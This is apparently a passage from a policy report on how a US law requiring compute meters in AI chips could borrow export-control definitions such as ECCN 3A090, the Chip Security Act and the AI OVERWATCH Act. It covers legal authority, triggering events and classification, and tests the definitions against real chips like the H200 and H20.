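The speed and density tests cover exactly the same combinations as the four tests in 3A090, though they look different. For example, between a TPP of 2,400 and 4,800, paragraph .b covers densities from 1.6 up to 5.92, and paragraph .a covers densities of 5.92 and above. Together they cover every density of 1.6 or more. The 5.92 figure only separates the two paragraphs, so a law that treats both alike can leave it out. The test that starts at a TPP of 1,600 can be merged in the same way. The merged version is simpler than BIS's own text, and a drafter who wants to cover everything in paragraphs .a and .b could use it.

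The bill still doesn't cover the same chips as the entry, because the bill excludes central processing units and any chip, however fast, that is not designed or marketed for data centers.

The bill's bandwidth tests cover chips that 3A090 does not. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read and write its working memory, which the bill calls DRAM. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. A processor with modest arithmetic speed can still be valuable for running a large model if its memory is fast, because much of the work is fetching the model's numbers. Fast links matter for training, where thousands of chips have to combine their results. Meeting any one bandwidth test is enough, with no minimum TPP, so the 2,368-TPP chip that falls outside 3A090 would be covered if its memory moved 1,400 gigabytes per second. These tests are the most useful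 idea in the bill for someone writing a metering mandate, because interconnect speed helps indicate whether a chip can work in a large cluster.

The new tests lack the technical notes that made the old ones attractive. The bill gives TPP and performance density the meanings they had in 3A090 on January 1, 2026, but it defines neither kind of bandwidth. Suppose a chip can send 600 gigabytes per second and receive 600 at the same time. Its interconnect bandwidth is 600 if the law counts one direction and 1,200 if it counts both, and the threshold lies between the two. Manufacturers often advertise the combined figure, but a company trying to keep its chip from being covered would have reason to prefer the one-way figure.

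It is also unclear whether the AI OVERWATCH Act covers network switches, which in a large data center can move several thousand gigabytes per second between processors. Huizenga's amendment excludes chips whose dominant function is routing traffic, but the Act has no such exclusion. Its numerical tests apply to chips with at least one "digital processing unit", and it does not define that term either. A drafter who adds a criterion to the export definition also has to add the measuring rules and exclusions that go with it.

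The bill also has a higher tier of "restricted" chips, for which the Commerce Department would have to refuse every license to a country of concern. A chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The H200 meets neither test, with a TPP of 15,832 and a performance density of roughly 19.4. But a chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 only has to meet the ordinary speed and density tests to be restricted. A new data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 and a performance density of 1.6 would therefore be in the higher tier, even though the H200, which is more than six times as fast, would be in the lower one.

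A mandate that borrows from this bill should use the definition of "covered integrated circuit" rather than "restricted integrated circuit." The restricted definition makes sense as a way to allow trade in some existing products while keeping future ones from China, but it would be an odd basis for deciding which chips need a meter.

Someone also has to keep copied numbers up to date. The Senate bill lets BIS change the technical parameters by notice in the Federal Register, but only starting 24 months after the government sends Congress a required AI strategy. BIS would have to consult congressional committees, submit an updated strategy and win a majority vote of the interagency committee on export policy. Representative Brian Mast offered essentially the same definition and update procedure for the House defense bill. His version differs mainly in the steps after a license application,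 spelling out how Congress could block a proposed sale by joint resolution.

### Relying on license status

A law can also base coverage on whether somebody needed or received permission to export the chip, rather than on the chip's description. The U.S. Senate's Chip Security Act does this for its reporting duty, which falls on "any person that has received a license or other authorization" to export a covered product. That person would have to tell BIS promptly about credible information that the product was somewhere other than the approved location, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

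One practical reason to write it that way is that a license application names a destination and a user, so the exporter and BIS can compare later evidence with it. If a chip approved for a data center in Malaysia turns up elsewhere, both know that something has gone wrong. An ordinary domestic sale creates no such record, and the buyer may move the chip from Texas to Ohio without telling anybody.

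Licensing rules change for reasons unrelated to the chip. For example, the sale of an H200 to a French company stopped needing a license in November 2026. A duty on license holders would formally have applied before the change but not after it, although the chip, the seller and the buyer were the same. No amendment to 3A090 would have warned a drafter of this.

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act seem to have moved away from tying duties to individual export licenses. A version printed in August 2025 still put the reporting duty on people who had received export authorization (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Huizenga's 2026 text instead has two provisions that do not depend on an individual license. One extends the duty of supplying records to everyone in the supply chain for exported products. The other allows a rule requiring a report whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm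 that a chip has not been diverted.

The AI OVERWATCH Act uses license status more narrowly, to define an exemption. A "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to many countries without the license that two named sections of the EAR would otherwise require, provided it kept ownership and control of them. Using license status is sensible here, since an exemption from licensing has to refer to licensing. But one of the conditions also concerns domestic chips. The company could not install a majority of its total TPP outside the United States, so it would have to add up the TPP of all its covered chips, including those it needs no permission to keep in the United States.

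License status is the weakest part of the export-control text to borrow for a duty that applies to every sale. It doesn't cover chips that are never exported, and for exported chips it changes with diplomatic decisions.

### Other laws that already use the categories

Tariff, outbound-investment and foreign-investment rules show that export-control definitions can work outside export licensing. But the details of these rules differ enough that treating them as a single precedent is misleading.

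| Regime | What it borrows | Does it change with the EAR? | Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor tariff, January 2026 | TPP, with its own ranges and added memory-bandwidth ranges | The ranges do not | Pay 25% on covered imports, subject to exemptions | Importer |
| Treasury's outbound investment rule | The "performance parameters" in 3A090.a | Probably, since the reference has no date | Do not make certain investments in Chinese designers of such chips | US investor |
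| Foreign-investment review | Control-list items controlled for specified reasons | Yes | File with the government before certain investments | Parties to the transaction |

The tariff is the clearest case of borrowing a measure without its thresholds. President Trump's proclamation of January 14, 2026 imposed a 25% duty on chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, and on chips with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800, is in the lower of these two narrow bands. A faster chip with a TPP of 18,000 is not subject to this duty because it falls between them.

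The tariff bands make more sense alongside the H200 licensing rule that BIS issued the next day than as an attempt to cover the most capable chips. That rule requires testing in an American laboratory, so chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers would enter the United States on the way. The proclamation exempted chips imported for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so it was not aimed at most of the domestic market. Its tariff bands would stay the same if BIS raised the 4,800 threshold in 3A090. A governance mandate could likewise adopt the export formula and set thresholds for its own purpose.

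Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, borrows more of the export text. It prohibits US persons from making certain investments in companies from China, Hong Kong or Macau that design a chip that "meets or exceeds the performance parameters in Export Control Classification Number 3A090.a". Investors must also notify Treasury about some deals with designers of less powerful chips. The investor, which may be a fund with no engineers, therefore has to find out what another company is designing.

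Treasury's wording works better for investors than "classified under 3A090.a" would, because a Chinese designer may never have assigned its product a US code, but an investor can ask for the chip's speed and die area. However, whether a chip is marketed for data centers is not obviously a "performance parameter", so a reader could argue that the wording adopts the numerical thresholds but not the exclusion for chips outside the data-center market. A mandate that borrows this wording should specify whether it also adopts the notes, including that exclusion.

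Drafters can refer to export-control text for one definition and copy it for another, as the same Treasury rule does. Its chip test refers to the export entry, while its supercomputer test repeats the speed and volume limits from BIS's 2022 rule. If BIS later changed both definitions, the chip test would probably change too, but the supercomputer test would stay as Treasury wrote it.

In December 2025 Congress wrote the outbound investment program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of that year's defense authorization. The Act extended the program to several countries besides China, including Russia and Iran, and gave Treasury 450 days to issue regulations. The program's obligations still fall on investors. Congress can cite it as a recent example of using AI-chip categories outside the export system, but not of requiring manufacturers to add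 anything to a chip.

Foreign-investment law borrows from the export-control text less directly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The statute's definition of "critical technologies" includes items on the Commerce Control List that BIS controls "for reasons relating to regional stability", among other reasons. BIS controls 3A090 chips for regional stability, so they count as critical technologies even though the statute doesn't mention 3A090.

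This method uses the reason for control in the entry's license table, which the other regimes don't use. A mistake in that table, like the one BIS corrected in February 2025, could matter to an investor even when it doesn't change the chip's speed or density.

Filing requirements also depend on license status. The parties must generally file at least 30 days before closing if the American business produces a critical technology and sending that technology to the foreign investor would require US authorization. If a French company were buying into an American designer of H200-class chips, the text of the EAR suggests that the chips alone could have triggered a filing while the worldwide license requirement was in force, but not after November 2026. The designer might still hold other technology that required a filing. Such changes are workable in an investment regime, because its purpose is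 to control whether a particular foreigner gets access to a particular technology. It would be much harder to build a safety feature into chips if its presence had to depend on the customer's nationality.

### Where the bills stand

Congress was close to acting on both chip bills in early December 2026 but had not enacted either. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a revised Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, Banks secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Adding measures to the defense bill is attractive because Congress passes one every year. By then lawmakers were trying to attach three China-focused export measures to it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described this as an escalation in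 the US-China technology rivalry.

Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The third measure, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. Negotiators expected to release the combined text within days.

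The definitions could still change. Faisal describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, but the ban on restricted chips in the Senate's AI OVERWATCH draft has no 18-month period, so negotiators evidently changed at least that part. They also kept inventory monitoring as an alternative to location tracking in the Chip Security Act, which would help with memory stacks that cannot report their location.

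Warren, who supports all three measures, summarized the tracking proposal as a rule that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Huizenga's draft expressly excludes chips inside the country, and the AI OVERWATCH Act regulates exports and transfers abroad. A drafter who wants the same feature in a chip shipped from an Arizona factory to a Texas data center can borrow their definitions, but must tie the duty to an event other than export or transfer abroad.

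## Attaching the duty to chips that are never exported

A law can borrow the definition of a 3A090 chip by citing it, but the citation doesn't give anyone the power to make a Texas data center install a meter. BIS gets its power from ECRA, which regulates particular movements of goods and technology. A duty that applies to domestic sales needs its own legal authority, its own triggering event, and someone to classify chips that no exporter has ever had to classify.

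### What ECRA lets BIS regulate

ECRA authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, as when one Malaysian cloud company sells its H200s to another. A sale from California to Texas isn't an in-country transfer, because it takes place within the United States.

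ECRA also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". If a California chip designer shows controlled design files to a visiting engineer from China, it has exported them to China. Letting the same engineer run a program on an H200 in Texas is not ordinarily an export, because using a chip doesn't reveal how to make one.

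Part 734 of the EAR uses broader language, which can mislead a drafter. Its list of items "subject to the EAR" starts with all items in the United States, apart from a few exclusions. That includes the H200 in Texas and also an office chair in Ohio, though nobody needs BIS's permission to move the chair to another room. Export rules apply to these items only when someone does something the rules regulate, so the phrase doesn't create a general power over everything on the list.

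Some export rules restrict domestic conduct. A California distributor may not sell an H200 to a Texas buyer if it knows the buyer plans to smuggle the chip to China. ECRA also lets BIS demand information from American companies and take "any other action necessary to carry out ECRA". The best argument for a domestic chip duty under existing law starts from these powers. Some smuggled chips are first sold in an ordinary domestic sale, so BIS could argue that it needs a location check on the chip before that sale.

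This argument has some force for location checks on chips that smugglers want, but much less for a workload meter, because knowing that a Texas company trained a large model rarely helps BIS enforce an export rule. A judge would also probably ask why Congress defined exports, reexports and transfers so carefully if the catch-all phrase let BIS regulate every domestic sale. ECRA exempts BIS from most ordinary court review, but a manufacturer could still argue that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority.

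Even BIS's authority over foreign data centers may not be fully settled. The remote-access rule of November 2026 closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips they could not buy, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Two weeks later, Nvidia asked Congress to "pass legislation to provide statutory authorization" for the new rules, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive was about to testify before the Senate, which gave the company political reasons to sound cooperative, so the request is weak evidence that BIS overstepped. But those rules concern exported chips, and a drafter shouldn't assume that BIS has similar power over chips that are never exported.

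### Other powers the government already has

The usual alternative is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president several powers over American industry for national defense. The executive order of October 2023 used the Act's information-gathering power to require reports from companies that were training the largest models or owned very large clusters. BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports routine, but had not finalized it when the next administration revoked the order. A regulator could use the same power to find out who owns large clusters today, but not to order Nvidia to add a circuit to its chips.

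The Act also lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other orders and allocate scarce materials. The government could place priority orders for chips with a security feature, and a designer might then find it easier to put the feature in its whole product line. But to control general distribution in the civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without significant disruption. AI chips may well be scarce, but scarcity doesn't justify requiring a meter on each one. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, which makes them hard to rely on for a feature that designers must plan years ahead.

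Emergency economic powers depend on a foreign connection. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used them to propose that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The rule would have applied to a data center in Texas, but only to its work for foreign customers. Federal purchasing rules don't have this limit. The government can refuse to buy or rent chips that lack a given feature, which would influence the large cloud companies that want its business. A company with no federal contracts could ignore the requirement.

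A duty on every covered chip therefore needs a new statute. Congress could enact one under its power over interstate commerce, but the statute would have to impose obligations that exporters already accept as license conditions. For example, BIS can require a buyer to allow inspections as a condition of a license, but an American company running chips it already owns has no license to which BIS could attach that condition. The Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that hotel owners must have a chance to contest a police demand for their guest registers before they are punished for refusing. A domestic chip inspector would need to give companies a similar chance to contest an inspection demand.

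### The Chip Security Act stops at the border

The Chip Security text that Huizenga offered in June 2026 provides the clearest evidence of how Congress views a domestic duty. One clause states that nothing in the text may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" apply its requirements to covered products in the United States. Read strictly, this means Congress isn't ordering the Commerce Department to regulate domestic chips, but isn't prohibiting it from doing so either. Another clause preserves whatever authority the department has under other laws.

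The practical effect is nearly the same as a prohibition, because the text gives the department no domestic power for the clause to remove. The original security requirement and the power to demand stronger mechanisms later both apply only to products that someone exports, reexports or transfers abroad. To regulate the Texas data center, the department would need authority from another source.

The clause shows what the sponsors were willing to promise in a bill about smuggling. It doesn't show that Congress would reject a separate domestic mandate, and members could reasonably think that location checks make sense abroad and are unnecessary at home. But the bill had wide bipartisan support and still included the reassurance, so someone evidently worried that chip tracking would spread to American customers. Sponsors of a domestic bill would have to address that worry directly.

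### Choosing the event that triggers the duty

| Domestic trigger | Who must comply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Designer, foundry or packaging firm | Chips made abroad |
| First sale | Seller | Chips a company builds for its own use |
| Installation in a data center | Data center operator | Chips already installed or used elsewhere |
| Operation above a given scale | Operator, cloud company or its customer | Small clusters and chips in storage |

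Manufacture seems the natural trigger for a duty to include a hardware feature, since nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip. But Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI processors, including the H200, so a duty on American manufacture alone would miss the report's usual example. It would also give designers a reason to keep production abroad. Applying the duty to imported chips as well fixes both problems.

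The drafter also has to decide whether the chip's designer or its foundry is responsible for complying. A foundry builds chips to the designer's plans and can't add a meter on its own. Huizenga's text accounts for this by not directing the department to apply its requirements to a fabricator unless the fabricator also designs the chip. A domestic law could likewise make the designer responsible and require a certificate from it before a chip enters the American market.

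First sale is easier to check because it leaves an invoice. However, some cloud companies design their own accelerators and rent out computing time on them, so their customers never buy a chip. The only sale may take place in Taiwan, when the foundry delivers to the designer. A statute can cover these chips by treating a designer's first use of its own chip, or a first lease, like a first sale. Federal vehicle-safety law is a useful model because it applies at several points. It prohibits making a noncompliant car for sale, selling it or importing it, and requires the manufacturer to certify that each car complies.

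A duty triggered by installation covers chips from any source, and data centers that draw a lot of power are hard to hide. Operators can comply by refusing chips that lack the required feature, which puts pressure on designers to include it. The duty is harder to apply to repairs. Suppose a chip fails in a company's cluster of H200s from 2024. If replacing it counts as an installation, the company may be unable to repair the cluster, because nobody makes an H200 with the required circuit. But exempting all replacements would let the company rebuild the whole cluster one chip at a time. Exempting a limited number of replacements each year would cover most honest repairs.

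The last trigger, operation above a given scale, comes closest to the purpose of metering large training runs. BIS already uses a similar trigger abroad. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centers already above the 12,000,000 TPP limit for Chinese-headquartered customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. A domestic mandate shouldn't copy that number, because the 90-day training run worked through earlier would need roughly 43 times as much total TPP. The low limit makes sense for catching any sizable use by a restricted company, but at home it would cover many clusters that could not finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time.

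An operating duty must also specify who counts as the operator. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips to train a model. The chips' owner has the billing records, but only the customer renting them knows what the job is. A sensible rule would require the owner to report capacity and usage, and the customer to answer questions about the model.

Newsroom America reports that Representative Foster plans a bill in the new year requiring licenses to operate advanced processors, with a check before a chip can connect. Before the Chip Security Act existed, he described an earlier version to Reuters in which chips would not start unless they were properly licensed under export controls. An H200 sold in Texas needs no export license, so the earlier version would have had no license to check. An operating license could apply to chips used domestically,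 but it isn't yet clear whether Foster intends that.

A metering mandate needs more than one trigger. The designer should have to build in the metering feature before a chip's first sale, import or use, and the operator should have to switch it on and report once a cluster passes the threshold.

### Who would classify a chip that stays at home

Companies usually classify their own products, and they do so when something is about to ship. A cloud company that designs an accelerator for its own American data centers may therefore never publish a classification. If it classified the chip before sending the design files to a foundry in Taiwan, the classification would stay in the two companies' files. Even if it asked BIS for a formal classification, ECRA's confidentiality rules would generally keep the request private.

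A domestic regulator can't assume that it will find a list of covered chips, because the export system collects little about some of the most important ones. Under a January 2025 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025), foundries report quarterly on the 3A090.a chips they make for less established designers, including product names and quantities. They don't have to report on chips made for designers on an approved list, which originally included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. BIS had vetted these companies and wanted to concentrate on riskier ones, which is reasonable for catching smugglers, but large cloud companies are also the most able to train a frontier model on their own chips.

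For chips that are never exported, a mandate could require the designer to file the chip's total processing performance, applicable die area and intended market before its first use. The designer could easily calculate the figures. Cloud companies would object to revealing the speed of unreleased chips, so the regulator could keep the figures confidential and publish only whether the law covers the chip. The regulator would also need the power to buy or borrow a sample and test it, because a company that must add an expensive feature only above a threshold has a reason to report a number just below it.

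### Why the foundry presumption doesn't transfer well

The export rules have one safeguard against possibly false numbers from a chip's designer. Under Note 1 to 3A090.a, an advanced logic chip is presumed to be a 3A090.a chip until a trusted company attests otherwise. The presumption applies when a foundry or packaging firm exports, reexports or transfers the chip.

Foundries had earlier been warned about designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 limits. A customer could order a die just under the transistor threshold and have another company package it into something faster. Contracts could also prevent a foundry from examining the design file. BIS therefore turned to facts that manufacturers can check and to attestations from companies it trusts.

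BIS initially approved 33 designers whose attestations can rebut the presumption. Most are familiar chip companies, but the list also includes Boeing and the payments company Block. Officials chose them based on factors such as export compliance, headquarters location and the ability to prevent diversion, none of which measures how useful a company's chips are for training AI.

A less established company can qualify as an "authorized" designer if it is headquartered in Taiwan or certain other eligible places, has no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to provide the foundry with information for BIS.

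A large laptop processor might have 45 billion transistors and a TPP of 1,000, well below 1,600, so it would meet none of the four tests in 3A090. If Qualcomm designed the chip, its attestation is enough to establish this, because Qualcomm is on the approved list. If a young Taiwanese company that has lost its authorized status designed the same chip, the foundry must presume that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. The packaging firm can't rebut the presumption by attesting to the transistor count, because 45 billion is over the limit. A domestic mandate that borrowed the presumption would therefore require a workload meter in the Taiwanese company's chip but not in Qualcomm's, even though their circuits are identical.

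The date when the young company loses its status has nothing to do with safety either. Under the 2025 rule, authorized designers would also need a pending application to join the approved list after April 13, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved that date to December 31, 2026, in a rule that took effect on April 7. An applicant can keep authorized status for a further 180 days, so a company that applies on the last day would have until about the end of June 2027. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

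This is routine for an export program. But if a domestic mandate had borrowed Note 1, a backlog of applications would have determined whether some companies had to treat their chips as covered that spring. A bill that names "3A090.a" might include the note by accident, because the note is part of the entry. Its drafter should say that coverage depends on the chip's measured performance and that Note 1 doesn't apply.

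A regulator needs a provisional rule for chips it can't yet test, and transistor count could still serve as one because it is available early. A mandate could presume that any data-center chip above a stated count is covered until its designer files performance figures, an option open to every designer. The regulator could demand a sample if a filing looked doubtful.

### Reaching domestic chips through shared designs

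Congress might get features into some chips that are never exported without regulating those chips. A chip company saves money by selling the same design everywhere, so a feature it needs for exports may end up in every copy. Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

Nvidia has since built software around that technology. In December 2025 Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech* summarized a Reuters report that the company had privately demonstrated an optional tool for estimating which country a chip was in. The tool combines the timing method with the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data during processing. By May 2026 Nvidia was offering the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, to customers at no charge, according to Converge Digest's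 *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Fleet Intelligence also monitors the health of a customer's processors, so an American operator might install it for ordinary business reasons.

Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia suggests that the company didn't find compulsory tracking technically difficult. He recalled its representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though Newsroom America adds that they never put it in writing. Better evidence came on November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in renting out AI processors) headquartered outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia would be unlikely to require this of its own customers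 if it thought the software couldn't work. This doesn't show that Nvidia could meter training runs as easily.

The November requirement also shows that Nvidia can make foreign neoclouds run the software while leaving it optional for American customers, even if both have the same processor. Nvidia called the software "opt-in" when it first promoted it. An export law could therefore put the capability for location checks into most new data-center chips without anyone in the United States ever using it.

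Domestic buyers also have less incentive to accept tracking, because they don't need approval to get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get that approval.

The Chip Security text would leave even more room for differences, because it would let the Commerce Department vary the required mechanism by region and company. It also counts periodic inspections and attestations as security mechanisms, and Rehman points out that any one of the listed options can be enough. If the department chose inspections for a data center in Malaysia, nobody would have to change the chip, so identical chips in Texas would have no new security feature.

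Some chips sold in the United States could still end up with a security mechanism because of the route they take through the supply chain. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a processor, an assembler in Mexico puts it in a server, and a company in Texas buys the server. If US export jurisdiction covers the shipment from Taiwan to Mexico, the law could require a security mechanism for that shipment. A mechanism built into the hardware would still be there when the server arrived in Texas, but the Chip Security text would not require the new owner to keep using it.

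Older chips and chips built only for domestic use would limit the effect further. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, a signed statement that the chip generates about its own identity. Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors, according to Voltgrid News. That leaves out the H200, even though it far exceeds the 3A090.a thresholds. Nvidia hasn't published the total number of its processors in use, so outsiders can't tell what share the tool covers. An accelerator that a cloud company uses only in the United States has no export version to share a feature with. If the company also puts the accelerator in its foreign data centers, an export duty can apply to those units and perhaps influence the whole design.

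Nvidia could require more of American customers by contract. Citing The Information, Faisal reports that the company now makes neoclouds hand over customer lists before it allocates processors, and that it can take processors back if a data center falls behind schedule. With that much leverage, Nvidia could also insist on location checks or usage reports for chips in the United States. But its leverage depends on demand exceeding supply, and it could drop these requirements as soon as a competitor offered similar chips without them.

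## Testing the definition on real chips

A drafter can see which chips a definition covers by applying it to products already on the market. Checking each chip takes only a few minutes if the manufacturer publishes its specifications. The definitions worth comparing are 3A090 as written, the same entry limited to data-center products, the parameters in the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act, and the band of chips that became eligible for case-by-case license review in January 2026.

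### The procedure

The definition applies to the packaged product that a customer installs, however many pieces of silicon, or dies, it contains. The control list treats a package of several dies as one circuit, so the TPP of the whole package counts. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, joins two dies and has a TPP of about 36,000. An inspector who counted by die would get two chips of about 18,000 each, both under the January rule's ceiling of 21,000. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, points out that Nvidia's chief executive counts each die as a separate processor, so the 6 million Blackwell processors he announced in late 2025 were 3 million packages.

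The next step is to calculate the TPP from the chip's peak dense speed at every bit length it supports and keep the highest result. The Bureau of Industry and Security assumes the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its own literature, so a datasheet is usually enough. Advertised figures are less reliable. Nvidia advertises its RTX 5090 gaming card at 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second, but that figure applies to 4-bit numbers and sparse matrices. The dense speed is half that, or 1,676 trillion, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704. Mistaking the advertised figure for a dense 8-bit speed would give 26,816.

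Classifying a chip under 3A090 requires its applicable die area only if its TPP is between 1,600 and 4,800. Manufacturers often leave this area off their datasheets, but a drafter can work around this by calculating the area at which the chip's classification would change.

Nobody outside the Chinese company Cambricon can be sure whether its data-center chip, the Siyuan 590, has a TPP above or below 4,800. Epoch lists three public performance figures: 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,096; 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 5,520; and a TPP of 4,493 from the research firm Bernstein. At 4,096, the chip would be in paragraph .a if its die area were no more than about 692 square millimeters, and in paragraph .b if it were larger. It would fall outside the entry only if its die area exceeded 2,560 square millimeters, about three times the H200's.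 A mandate that borrows both paragraphs therefore almost certainly covers the Siyuan 590, but one that borrows only paragraph .a might not.

The next question is whether the manufacturer designs or markets the product for data centers. This matters only below a TPP of 4,800 under 3A090 as written, but for every chip under the AI OVERWATCH Act.

The Act's other tests use a chip's memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, which the bill doesn't define. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined both in its January 2026 rule, and a drafter could copy its wording. The rule defines interconnect bandwidth as the combined rate in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other circuits in the same package. Copying this definition would make clear that the Act's threshold counts both directions. Memory bandwidth covers working memory inside and outside the package.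 A designer can't keep fast memory from being counted by putting it at the far end of a link, because the rule counts that traffic as either memory or interconnect bandwidth.

A mandate's regulator could also use the laboratory test in the January rule to check doubtful numbers. The laboratory picks a representative sample from each batch and confirms that the chips perform at or below the specifications in the license application.

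### Results for eleven chips

The table applies the procedure to seven Nvidia products and four from other companies. The TPP figures for Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2 are approximate. They are Epoch's estimates of each chip's speed relative to Nvidia's H100, multiplied by the H100's TPP of 15,832. The H100 computes as fast as the H200 but has less memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a range because published figures differ.

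| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3A090 as written | 3A090, data-center products only | AI OVERWATCH parameters | January 2026 band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 1,555 to 2,039 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
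| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 or more | About 22,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 1,008 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | 1,792 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google TPU v7 | About 36,400 | About 7,400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About 10,400 | About 2,900 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
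| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,480 to 12,800 | About 3,200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the chip is below both ceilings, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The band has no minimum, so a phone processor would also get a "yes". This is harmless in a licensing rule because phones don't need a license. But a mandate that used the band would cover the phone processor and leave out Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of data-center chips.

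The MI325X is very close to the ceiling of 21,000. AMD gives its 16-bit speed as 1.3 quadrillion operations per second, which produces the 20,800 in the table. The unrounded figure of 1,307.4 trillion produces 20,918, which is 82 points below the ceiling. The rule names this chip as an example of what qualifies, so BIS probably chose the ceiling with it in mind. A statute with a threshold this close to a real product should specify whether companies may round performance figures.

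Most of the other results are not close to a threshold. The first three definitions nearly always agree on ordinary data-center chips, and the H200 and TPU v7 would still meet all three if a datasheet figure were disputed. Only the A100 is close, exceeding the 4,800 threshold by 4%. The definitions differ over the H20 and the gaming cards.

### The H20 in full

The H20 is a slowed-down relative of the H200 that Nvidia made for China. It performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 74 MacTOPS:

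TPP = 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

Its 8-bit speed is 296 trillion, which gives the same score. The H20 therefore has exactly the speed of the "slower chip" in the earlier training-run example. Nvidia builds it on the same die as the H200, about 814 square millimeters, with much of the computing circuitry disabled:

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

| Test | Requirement | H20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
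| 3A090.a.1 | TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | Fails |
| 3A090.a.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | Fails on density |
| 3A090.b.1 | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Fails on TPP |
| 3A090.b.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Fails on density |

The chip misses test .b.1 by only 32 points of TPP and misses .b.2 by about 9% in density. Its disabled circuits keep its density down because the formula counts the whole area of a die, including parts that don't work. A designer can therefore lower a chip's density by turning circuits off. If Nvidia had built a chip of the same speed on a die of 740 square millimeters or less, 3A090 would have covered it.

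The speed and density tests in the U.S. Senate's AI OVERWATCH text cover the same combinations as 3A090, so the H20 doesn't meet those either. Its main links to other chips carry about 900 gigabytes per second, below the bill's interconnect threshold of 1,100. But the bill covers any chip that meets one of its tests, and the H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is nearly three times the 1,400 threshold.

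### Why memory bandwidth matters for running models

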